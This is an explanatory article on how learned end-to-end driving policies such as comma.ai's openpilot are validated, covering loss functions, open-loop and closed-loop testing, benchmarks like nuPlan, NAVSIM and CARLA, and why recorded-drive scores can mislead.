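# Validating learned end-to-end driving policies: simulators, road tests and errors in the loss function

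## Learned driving policies and the ways of testing them

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that maps sensor data, usually camera images, directly to a driving plan or to steering and acceleration, without hand-written driving rules. Developers train it mostly on recordings of people driving. Validation establishes whether the policy drives safely enough to release. Ordinary software testing is not enough, because the network has no written rules that developers can check one at a time. They have to judge the policy by its driving instead, so they compare its output with recorded human drives, let it steer a simulated car, and try it on real roads.

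The running example is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai. Owners fix a small device with cameras to the windscreen, plug it into the car's electronics, and let it steer and control speed while they supervise. By late 2026, more than 30,000 cars had the device. The company publishes the software that runs in the car and has described its training methods and many of its bugs. But the training code remains private, as chief technology officer Harald Schäfer acknowledged on the podcast Practical AI.

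### From camera images to steering

In a paper from comma.ai, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, write the policy π as a function from everything observed and done so far to a probability distribution over the next action:

π : ((o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)) ↦ p(a_{T+1} | o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

Each observation o consists of camera images, in practice one from a wide-angle camera and one from a narrow-angle camera. Each action a is a pair of numbers, the desired curvature of the car's path and the desired acceleration, which is negative for braking. The curvature is zero for straight ahead and 0.01 per metre for a bend with a radius of 100 metres.

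In openpilot, two networks run in series. The larger one condenses each frame into a compact set of features, and the smaller one takes the last two seconds of features and outputs the action. The networks also mark lane lines and road edges for the driver's display, but the steering does not use them. Conventional code translates the action into messages on the car's internal data network. So even an end-to-end product contains a good deal of hand-written software, which engineers can test in the usual ways.

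An older design divides driving into modules. A perception module finds lane markings, vehicles and traffic lights, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and a planning module picks a path using hand-written rules and a hand-tuned optimiser. Engineers can examine each module separately, for instance by counting the pedestrians that the perception module missed. An end-to-end policy offers few intermediate results to examine. Its advocates accept this drawback because, as Goff and colleagues argue, modular systems need heavy engineering to cope with the variety of real roads, whereas a learned policy can improve with more data and computing power.

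Most commercial systems fall between the two designs. On Practical AI, Schäfer said that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, still uses a lot of classical detection alongside its end-to-end research, and that Tesla is trying to shift fully to end-to-end driving. His own product also combines the two. In the road trials that Goff and colleagues report, the learned policy steered, while a classical cruise control set the speed using radar and a detector for the car ahead.

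### Imitation learning and the loss function

Imitation learning is the simplest way to obtain a policy. Developers collect pairs of situations and human actions, then train a network to produce the human's action when given the situation. The loss function is the formula that scores the network's output during training. For each example, the training program computes the loss, calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After millions of repetitions, the network's outputs are close to what the human drivers did.

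A very simple loss would be the distance between the predicted path and the path that the human drove. The one that Goff and colleagues use is a little richer, because it also has the network estimate its own uncertainty. For a single predicted quantity it takes the form

L = |y − μ| / b + log(2b)

where y is the recorded value, μ the prediction and b the estimated spread of the error. A large b softens the penalty for a miss, but the logarithm makes a large b costly in itself, so training pushes b towards the typical size of the error. For the path ahead the network puts out five candidate trajectories, since a driver approaching a fork might reasonably go either way and the average of the two would lead into the barrier.

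This formula has no term for lanes, collisions or comfort. Its only standard of good driving is closeness to the recorded examples. If the recorded value y is wrong, or the code computes L incorrectly, training will still run and the loss will still fall.

### The car 10 centimetres off centre

A driving policy trained by imitation can fail to keep a car centred in its lane even when the code and the data are correct. comma.ai's engineers explain this with a thought experiment. A human driver in the middle of a long, straight motorway lane will most likely carry straight on, so a well-trained network predicts a straight path. If the car is 10 cm to one side, the human's most likely path is still straight ahead, because few people bother to correct 10 cm, and the network again predicts a straight path. This is correct as a forecast of human behaviour but useless as a steering command, since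 it leaves the car off-centre. If a gust of wind or a delay in the steering adds another few centimetres, the network still predicts a straight path and the added error remains.

The company met this problem at the outset. Its founder George Hotz, writing as geohot, in *Imitation Learning*, recalled that the first model predicted a steering angle from each image, scored very well on recordings kept out of training, and drove for perhaps ten seconds before accumulated error carried the car to one side of the lane. The first working version of openpilot got round this with a correction term:

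steering angle = f_steer(image) − α · f_lane(image)

Here f_lane estimates how far the car is from the middle of the lane markings, and α sets how strongly the system pulls it back. The fix worked, but it put a hand-made concept back into a learned system. As geohot pointed out, a sensor can measure a steering angle, but "lane lines" have no clear definition, so the company had to decide the right answer for every training image.

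On-policy training removes the need for that correction. The policy trains on situations it created itself, usually in a simulator, so the training data include its mistakes and how to recover from them. Off-policy training uses only recorded human drives. In Goff and colleagues' on-policy scheme, many copies of a simulator run in parallel. In each, the current policy issues steering and acceleration commands, a vehicle model turns them into motion, and the simulator produces the next image. A separate supervising network proposes the right action for that moment. The simulated drives then go to a central program, which adjusts the policy to match the supervisor's proposals and sends the new version back to the simulators.

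Each simulated drive starts from a real recording. The supervisor can propose a way back because, unlike the policy, it also receives a second of footage from later in that recording. It plans a path from where the simulated car has strayed to where the human driver ended up. For the car 10 cm off centre, the target is now a slight turn towards the middle. To make such deviations common, comma.ai disturbs the simulated car on purpose. The company's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026) list steering lag, sideways acceleration, road pitch and errors in gas and brake response among the disturbances, and describe this noise as essential to making the policy robust in the real world.

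### Open loop, closed loop and the kinds of simulator

The same distinction applies to testing. An open-loop test compares the policy's outputs with a recorded drive, but the outputs don't affect what the policy receives next. If the policy outputs a turn at the wrong moment, the next frame still comes from the human's drive, in which the car never turned. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so change the next image. The car in the thought experiment would easily pass an open-loop test, because the human also went straight, but it would fail a closed-loop test as soon as the drift became visible. Developers use both kinds of test. NVIDIA, for example, offers open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks with its 2026 driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super.

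Testing on real roads is closed-loop, but it is slow and hazardous, and no situation recurs exactly. Simulators are the alternative, and they differ mainly in how they produce the next image once the car has left the recorded path.

In a hand-coded simulator such as CARLA or MetaDrive, developers program the roads, physics and traffic, and a graphics engine draws the scene from any position. The car can go anywhere, but it encounters only what the developers built. A reprojective simulator starts from real footage. It estimates the distance to each point in the image, shifts the points to show the scene from a slightly different position, and fills in whatever the original camera could not see. This captures the variety of real streets but works only for short distances from the original camera position, typically less than four metres according to Goff and colleagues.

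A world model is a neural network that generates the next camera image from past images and the car's motion. To work as a simulator, it must generate video that matches this motion as well as looking realistic. Schäfer explained on Practical AI that if the car turns left by 10 degrees, the video has to show a turn of 10 degrees, and that his team had to depart from published work on video generation to achieve this accuracy. All simulators leave some artefacts, which are features that real driving lacks and that a policy may come to rely on.

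Developers use simulators both to train policies and to test them, and it helps to keep the two uses separate. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), observes that a world model for training one particular policy and a world model for evaluating many may have the same architecture and differ only in function. This difference is important for validation because a training simulator's flaws can carry over into the policy, while a flawed test simulator can give wrong results. When one simulator serves for both, a policy that depends on a flaw will also pass the test, because the same flaw is present there. comma.ai trains in reprojective and learned simulators and runs closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, whose images come from an unrelated source.

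Comma.ai is no longer the only company to train driving policies inside a learned simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a world model that receives the planned path from an end-to-end policy and calculates where the car would go. Xiaomi then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training favours those that score higher. The score replaces the human example used in imitation learning, so a badly chosen score can do the same kind of damage as a badly chosen loss.

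### Who is responsible for the driving

How much evidence a release needs depends on who has to deal with the policy's mistakes. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. According to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 2 system continuously assists with both steering and speed while the driver remains fully responsible. A Level 4 system is fully responsible within limited service areas, and nobody in the car needs to be able to drive. SAE Update (2021), the organisation's magazine, calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". From here on, "driver-assistance system" means Level 2 and "driverless system" means Level 4.

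The levels of driving automation define how the driver and the system share the work, but indicate little about how well the system drives. A Level 2 system may drive for hours without help, but the person behind the wheel still has to watch the road. A disengagement, when the driver or the system ends automated control, is therefore normal at Level 2, whereas a driverless system has to bring the car to safety by itself. openpilot is a Level 2 system, and comma.ai's *Safety* page requires the driver to pay attention at all times but acknowledges that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use. NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven, as Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

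### How openpilot's training changed

The idea of a learned simulator goes back to a 2016 comma.ai paper, but for years the company's product depended on lane lines to stay in its lane. According to Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, the first release that could steer well without them came in March 2021. Users had to switch the feature on until it became the default in July 2022. End-to-end speed control followed in November 2022 as an option marked experimental. The company trained these models on-policy, in a simulator that altered real footage.

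Before version 0.10, released in 2025, openpilot's models predicted where a human driver would be, and a hand-tuned optimiser worked out how to get there from the car's present position. *openpilot 0.10* reports that a world model with knowledge of the future replaced that optimiser as the supervisor in training, while the images still came from the reprojective simulator. In version 0.11, the world model supplied the images too. *openpilot 0.11* explains that the older simulator could show only small departures from the recorded speed, so the policy had seen few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed and did not reliably hold one on the motorway.

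comma.ai describes the 0.11 policy as "fully trained in a learned simulation" and, to its knowledge, the first such robot shipped to real users. The description fits the small network that chooses the actions. The larger network, which extracts features from the images, still trains off-policy.

### The checks before a release

Developers test a new openpilot model first with the checks that are easiest to run, beginning with an open-loop score. Goff and colleagues ran each policy over 1,500 one-minute recordings held out of training and measured the average error of its predicted path. Developers then run closed-loop tests in MetaDrive. In 24 scenarios the car starts slightly out of position, on straights and in bends, and has to settle where a human would drive. In another 20 it has to complete a lane change. The company also adds tests for specific concerns. Before releasing version 0.10,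 which was meant to detect stationary cars better, it ran 25 scenarios in CARLA in which the car approached a stopped vehicle at various speeds.

The model then has to work as part of a product. *Safety* lists three kinds of test before each software release. Software-in-the-loop tests run the driving software on an ordinary computer with artificial or recorded inputs. Hardware-in-the-loop tests run it on the actual device, and comma.ai keeps ten devices in a cupboard continuously replaying recorded routes. In-vehicle tests run it in a car. These tests can catch software crashes and missed deadlines, which can't be detected by scoring the network alone.

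comma.ai gives new versions to volunteers first. It offers a development branch called nightly for people willing to run unfinished software, and a staging branch for those who want a release slightly early. The 0.11 model entered nightly on 19 January 2026 and reached ordinary users on 17 March (the release date given by kvynlim in *comma.ai openpilot*), so volunteers drove with it for about eight weeks before that. Some features also go through shadow mode, in which the software computes and records a result without acting on it. The company did this with a live estimate of each car's steering delay, checked the data, and let the estimate influence the steering one release later.

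After deployment, Goff and colleagues followed 500 users for about two months and recorded the share of driving time and distance with the system engaged. They chose this measure because drivers of a Level 2 system are expected to take over occasionally, so a count of disengagements alone is hard to interpret. The measure indicates how willing people were to use the policy but does not establish how safely it drove.

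## Scoring a policy on recorded drives

The cheapest check on a driving policy is an open-loop test, which needs no car or simulator and can be split across many computers. Before training, developers set aside whole recorded drives rather than individual frames, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and a network trained on one would do well on the other. After training, they run the policy on the held-out frames. At each frame it outputs a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds. A program measures the distance between this trajectory and the path the human driver took, then averages it over all frames.

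The usual measure is the average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

Here p̂_t is the predicted position at time step t, p_t is the human's position, and T is the number of steps. Suppose the policy's path is 0.1 m from the human's after one second, 0.3 m after two, 0.6 m after three and 1.0 m after four. The ADE is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5 m. The final displacement error is the last distance, 1.0 m. For a single quantity such as acceleration, developers use the mean absolute error, which averages the differences, ignoring their sign. If a human brakes at 0, 1 and 2 m/s² in three frames and the policy outputs 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and their mean is 0.5 m/s².

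Some policies, such as openpilot's, propose several trajectories. Researchers often score only the one closest to the human driver's path. This is fair at a fork in the road, but it gives full credit for a good trajectory even if the policy would have driven another.

Like the loss function, these measures don't account for what surrounds the car, so a half-metre error towards a lorry gets the same score as one towards an empty hard shoulder.

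### How small errors grow

An open-loop test puts the policy back in the human's position at every frame, so errors never build up as they do on the road. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much harm this build-up can do. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at any one decision, measured in the situations that the human driver meets. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let each decision cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). The expected total cost J then satisfies

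J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

The square arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake the car may be in a situation that no training example covers, and in the worst case all the remaining decisions, up to T of them, are bad too.

If a policy makes one decision per second with a mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows 60² × 0.0001 = 0.36 bad decisions in a one-minute drive and 600² × 0.0001 = 36 in a ten-minute drive. The bound grows a hundredfold when the drive is ten times as long. A policy with the same mistake rate that recovered immediately from every mistake would make only Tε bad decisions on average, or 0.006 and 0.06. An open-loop test measures ε but not recovery, so it can't distinguish this policy from one that reaches the bound.

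The bound describes the worst case, and many small deviations do no harm. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that on-policy training can reduce the growth to roughly linear in T, as long as the policy can correct its mistakes quickly.

### When the better forecaster drives worse

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, measured how far open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. They used nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with its own simulator. nuPlan gives each planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so perception errors don't affect the scores. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulated drives and covers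 collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small learned network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (larger learned network) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned, no data on the car's own motion) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (hand-written rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
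| PDM-Closed (rules, 15 candidate paths) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open was the best at predicting the human driver's path but among the worst at driving in simulation. In one scenario it predicted the human's lane correctly, but in simulation it extrapolated its own small errors until the car left the road. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that accelerates towards a target speed and eases off as the gap to the car ahead closes, stayed safely on the road in the same scenario. It got a poor open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human.

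Two of the experiments show that the open-loop score is only loosely related to how well a policy drives. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score in reacting traffic from 77 to 54. nuPlan's steering controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so PDM-Hybrid keeps the rule-based path for those two seconds and uses a network to adjust the rest. This doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score without changing how the car drove. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

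*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, reports the same pattern but warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage, because the reacting traffic also follows IDM. That can't explain much of the result, since IDM scored almost the same when the traffic replayed its recorded movements. The success of hand-written rules is hard to generalise, because it was shown only for the planners of 2023, with perfect perception, in one simulator.

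### Scoring well without cameras

A related problem arose with camera-based end-to-end policies, which many researchers compared by displacement error on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Ego-MLP that received no images, only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command. Its average error over the next three seconds was 0.35 m. Two camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, reached 0.37 m and 0.46 m when their planners also received data on the car's motion. With no such data anywhere in the system, their errors were 1.25 m and 1.03 m.

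The dataset explains much of this. The car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so keeping its current speed and direction is usually close to what the human driver did. The full systems had learned the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its object detection collapsed but its planned path hardly changed. Setting its speed input to 100 m/s made the path absurd.

They also found that Ego-MLP's planned paths crossed the edge of the road 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.93% for UniAD without motion data, even though this version of UniAD had nearly three times the displacement error.

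Later benchmarks removed many of the easy scenes, but the shortcut is still a training problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an openly published driving policy, describes how a policy that extrapolates its own speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The published policy's developers therefore withhold the speed until the network has learned to interpret images.

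### Simulating four seconds

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps real camera images but replaces the distance measure. The benchmark excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. That strategy scored 79% on the unfiltered data but only 22% on the remaining scenes, where the human drivers scored 95%.

The policy then receives the images from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple vehicle model follows that path across a map, in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no second look, so the simulator never has to produce a new image. The score is

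PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time gap from a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, even if the human driver took a different one. A path that leaves the drivable area scores 0, however well it does on the other measures.

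On this test, a network without cameras scored 65.6 out of 100, several sensor-based policies scored about 84, and human drivers scored 94.8. The best policies have since roughly matched the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a camera-based policy called DrivoR, trained with additional simulated data.

NAVSIM's score follows closed-loop results much better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for policies that had also driven in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the policies in the same order. The correlation with Bench2Drive results was 0.90 for NAVSIM across eight policies and −0.36 for displacement error across seven. A negative correlation is expected for displacement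 error, since a low error should go with a high driving score, but with so few policies the figure is compatible with no relationship.

Even the better measure misranked some policies. SafeDrive had the best collision and road-keeping scores of the eight policies and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as slow driving. Eight policies are a small sample, and repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same policy can differ by about five points.

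### Adding a test of recovery

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test because the policy plans only once. A policy that can't correct its own mistakes may therefore score well. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage to address this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), and the result became NAVSIM v2.

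Before any policy takes the test, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders images from positions around the point that the human reached after four seconds. The positions lie up to 2 m to either side and at various distances along the road. In the first stage, the policy plans from the real images and the simulator works out where the car would end up. In the second, the policy plans again from each set of rendered images. The starting points nearest to where its first plan ended count most:

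score = s₁ × Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here s₁ is the first-stage score, sᵢ is the score from starting point i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9, and two nearby starting points have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores of 1.0 and 0.5. The second stage then scores 0.9, and the total is 0.81.

Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop scores in nuPlan was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Each scene took an average of 13 planner runs, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation. But nuPlan's closed-loop simulator doesn't supply camera images, so this correlation doesn't show whether the rendered images are good enough.

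Cao and colleagues checked the rendered images separately, using a policy trained only on real ones. The policy scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on images rendered from the original positions, but 44.2 on images rendered from the displaced positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the displacement and little from the rendering. DrivoR, which scored close to human drivers on the first version of NAVSIM, scored 54.5 on the harder scenes of NAVSIM v2 in March 2026. The researchers do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

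### Where the gap comes from

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why policies with good open-loop scores fail when they control the vehicle. They rebuilt 421 of NAVSIM's harder scenes in MetaDrive and let published policies drive in them for eight seconds. Their driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by the average quality of the driving. The human drives scored 91.1. DiffusionDrive, a policy trained on NAVSIM data, scored 43.3, and a published version of DrivoR scored 42.8.

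The researchers split the gap into two parts. One comes from a change in observations, because MetaDrive's graphics look different from camera footage. They define it as the score a policy would get with familiar images minus its score with the new ones, with the planning part of the network unchanged. To reduce it, they rendered recorded moments in MetaDrive and trained an extra network to align the policy's internal features for the real and rendered versions. This restored much of the lost accuracy.

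The other part is a mismatch of objectives, which they found to be the main cause. Training scores a four-second path as if the car would follow it to the end and other traffic would not react to the car. In the closed-loop test, the car follows only the first half-second before the policy plans again. So the policy has learned to rank candidate paths by the wrong standard. A later section covers misspecified losses like this one. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulation ran longer than the policy's planning horizon.

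DiffusionDriveV2 illustrates the mismatch. Its developers modified DiffusionDrive by reinforcement learning, with an open-loop score as the reward. The new version did better than the original on NAVSIM, but in BridgeSim it scored 29.8 to the original's 43.3. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simulator reconstructed from real footage and also found that accumulated error did more harm than imperfect simulated images.

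Zhao and colleagues then corrected the policies without retraining them, by aligning the features, re-scoring the candidate paths and keeping the previous plan unless a new one was better. DiffusionDrive's score rose from 43.3 to 67.8, and that of another policy, RAP, rose from 52.1 to 80.9. These gains support their diagnosis but probably overstate the method's benefit, because the re-scoring uses much the same formula as the test and assumes an accurate map and knowledge of how nearby vehicles are moving.

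openpilot 0.11 scored 64.8, the highest of the uncorrected policies. That fits the case for on-policy training, but openpilot also differs from the others in its data and network design. comma.ai's comparison of three of its own policies, which the next section describes, is a closer test.

### Catching regressions

A recorded-drive score is more useful for comparing successive versions of one policy than for ranking different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo which found that, within one family of models, a power law linked open-loop loss to closed-loop failures as data and computing power increased. The relationship did not hold across different architectures.

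The test's scores are also repeatable. *NAVSIM* reports identical scores when the same deterministic policy is tested twice. When one network was retrained from three different random starting points, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. A drop of half a point after a software change may therefore be chance, but a drop of three points deserves investigation. The cause could be a corrupted batch of training data, a camera image with its colours in the wrong order, or a network that lost precision when it was converted to run on the car's device. Developers can find these faults within hours, before they start simulations or road tests.

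An overall average can still hide a serious fault. If other cars cut in during 1% of the frames, and the policy's error in those frames rises from 1 m to 3 m, the average over all frames rises by only 2 cm. Developers can catch such faults by keeping separate scores for cut-ins, stopped vehicles, sharp bends and other important situations.

The score can also get worse when the driving improves. In the earlier example of the car 10 cm off centre, the human in the recording drove straight on. A new version that steers gently back to the middle will have a larger displacement error on that frame than the old version, which let the car drift.

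## Driving the policy in a hand-coded simulator

When a policy steers back towards the middle of its lane in a simulator, the car moves there, so developers can see that the correction was right. Hand-coded simulators such as MetaDrive and CARLA suit this test because developers know the car's exact position throughout and can repeat the same situation as often as they like.

### Building a scenario test

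Developers first choose a road, such as a straight motorway or a bend of known radius, and then set the car's starting position in the lane, heading and speed. Other vehicles may be absent, follow a fixed script, replay recorded movements, or react through a formula such as IDM. Finally, developers set a pass criterion, such as requiring the car to be within 20 cm of a target position after ten seconds without having touched a lane line.

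The simulator then repeats the cycle of image, action and movement many times per simulated second. The vehicle model, which turns each action into movement, can be very simple. On a straight road it needs only two equations:

Δθ = κ · v · Δt

Δy = θ · v · Δt

Here y is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, θ its heading relative to the lane in radians, v its speed, and κ the curvature the policy requests. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 25 cm to the right of the middle. If the policy requests a leftward curvature of 0.0004 per metre for one second, the car moves 12.5 cm towards the middle but points about half a degree to the left. An equal rightward curvature for the next second brings it to the middle, pointing straight ahead. If the policy steers back too late, the car overshoots and has to return from the other side. If this keeps happening, the car weaves down the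 road.

A policy can come to depend on a vehicle model that is simpler than a real car. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies for the Estonian city of Tartu in a fast, simplified simulator. At first the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, so the researchers added a limit on tyre friction. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy the size of the variation. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, which has more complex vehicle dynamics, because they steered too much or too little.

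Each run tests only one starting state. A policy may recover when the car starts 20 cm to the left of its lane position but not when it starts 20 cm to the right, or on a straight but not in a bend, so developers repeat each scenario from different starting states.

### comma.ai's 44 scenarios

The MetaDrive suite that Goff and colleagues published in 2025 follows this plan, with 24 lane-centring and 20 lane-change scenarios. The lane-centring scenarios accept any position where a human driver would settle, even if it isn't the exact middle of the lane. The lane-change scenarios trigger the manoeuvre with the same brief input signal that precedes lane changes in training.

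The researchers put three policies through the suite and also scored them on the 1,500 held-out recordings:

| How the policy trained | Lane centring passed | Lane changes passed | Trajectory error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| On-policy, reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| On-policy, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

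If comma.ai had chosen a policy by trajectory error alone, it would have picked the one that failed 31 of the 44 scenarios. That policy's error was about 2% lower than that of the policy that passed all 44.

This comparison is easier to interpret than those between rival designs in the previous section. All three policies come from comma.ai, share a design and use image networks trained on recordings. They differ mainly in how the smaller network that chooses the actions was trained. MetaDrive's unfamiliar graphics affected all three, so the graphics are unlikely to explain why only one failed.

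The perfect scores are less informative than the failures, because a policy that failed in one out of ten such situations would still pass all 24 lane-centring scenarios about 8% of the time. The single failed lane change is also too little evidence to show that either of the two on-policy versions is better than the other, and both later steered users' cars.

None of the three policies was trained in MetaDrive, so the test is partly independent of the training. The images are more independent than the situations, because the scenarios start with small offsets and the policies already practice recovering from small offsets during on-policy training. If the engineers left something out of both the training and the test, such as a kind of road, they would not notice a policy's failure to handle it.

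The published suite covers only steering, and Goff and colleagues left tests of speed control for later work. A policy could therefore pass all 44 scenarios without braking. Before version 0.10, comma.ai partly filled this gap by running 25 approaches to a stopped car in CARLA.

### Testing the whole system

A network that passes such scenarios can still fail in a car if the software around it is faulty. openpilot's public code therefore includes a driving test among the automated checks on proposed changes. The test runs the complete openpilot software in MetaDrive and requires it to drive a set track, which it can do only if the network, the messages between openpilot's programs and the commands sent to the car all work together. For example, a reversed sign in the steering command would not change any of the network's scores but would quickly take the car off the track.

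This test replaced part of an older check that compared the network's outputs with stored reference values. The old check rarely failed, gave no information about driving behaviour, and needed a manual update for every new model. comma.ai now posts plots of the old and new outputs beside the proposed change and leaves the author to judge them. The company also stops every automated test after one minute, so the simulated drive can reveal only faults that appear quickly.

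comma.ai keeps its more extensive tests of driving behaviour in its private training code, but it has released some results. With *openpilot 0.9.9*, it began publishing reports on each new model. One report compares the model's planned path with a human driver's route through traffic cones. Schäfer said on Practical AI that, in tests, a driving model ten times larger recognised green lights in difficult situations about twice as often. He did not describe how the company ran these tests or what a model must achieve before release. Outsiders can therefore check that openpilot completes a track in MetaDrive, but not what standard comma.ai applies to traffic lights.

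### CARLA and Bench2Drive

Academic researchers mostly use CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns with traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates the realism of CARLA's images as medium and of MetaDrive's as low. CARLA's standard benchmark has routes of 1 to 3 km that take several minutes each. Its designers based the hazards on a US government classification of situations that lead to crashes. Many are triggered events, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road when the car comes near. Bench2Drive also runs in CARLA but uses shorter routes.

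Both benchmarks combine progress and mistakes into a driving score:

DS = (1/n) Σ RCᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

RCᵢ is the fraction of route i that the car completes, and each pᵢⱼ is a penalty factor below 1 for one infraction on that route. If a car completes 80% of a route and commits two infractions with factors of 0.7 and 0.5, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. The success rate counts only routes that the car finishes in time without a collision or traffic violation.

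People script the traffic in a hand-coded simulator, so a policy's score depends partly on how they script it. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the infractions of a policy called GIGAFLOW on CARLA's routes. In 20% of them, a pedestrian or cyclist darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. Another 33% came from gridlock among CARLA's own vehicles, and 16% from imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. The researchers argue that a policy could prevent the collisions with darting pedestrians and cyclists only by drastically overfitting to that scenario, for example by learning where the script places its pedestrians.

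Developers can also unintentionally tune a policy to one benchmark. KE:SAI noted in November 2026 that earlier driving models with fully public code and data either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each one. It evaluated its own policy on six benchmarks.

### Recorded traffic inside CARLA

DriveE2E replaces the scripts with recorded traffic. Yu and colleagues filmed 15 junctions in Beijing for over 100 hours with cameras mounted high above the road. Software detected and tracked the road users, and the researchers selected 800 clips. They rebuilt each junction in CARLA, including its lanes, buildings and traffic lights, and matched the weather and time of day. In each clip they chose one vehicle for the policy to drive, and the others repeated their recorded movements.

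They trained five published designs on 400 of the clips and tested them on others:

| Policy | Open-loop error (m) | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 8.36 | 29 | 1% |
| TCP | 2.56 | 48 | 10% |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 61 | 30% |
| VAD | 0.89 | 62 | 35% |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 78 | 47% |

AD-MLP receives only the car's own past motion, which was enough for a good open-loop score on nuScenes. But at busy junctions its error was eight times UniAD's. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores are still informative if the scenes are hard enough. Even so, UniAD drove much better than VAD, which had the lowest open-loop error.

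UniAD stopped correctly at every red light but succeeded in only 41% of the scenarios where it had to compete with other vehicles for space, and in 46% of the scenarios involving pedestrians or cyclists. These figures are a poor guide to how well the designs can perform, because the researchers shortened UniAD's training to save computing time.

Replayed traffic also creates errors. In one failed run, VAD accelerated too slowly while going straight, and the vehicle behind drove into it. A real driver would probably have braked, but the replayed vehicle could only repeat its recorded movement. Yu and colleagues accepted this limitation because controlling so many road users individually would be slow, and because existing models of reacting traffic can behave erratically at dense junctions.

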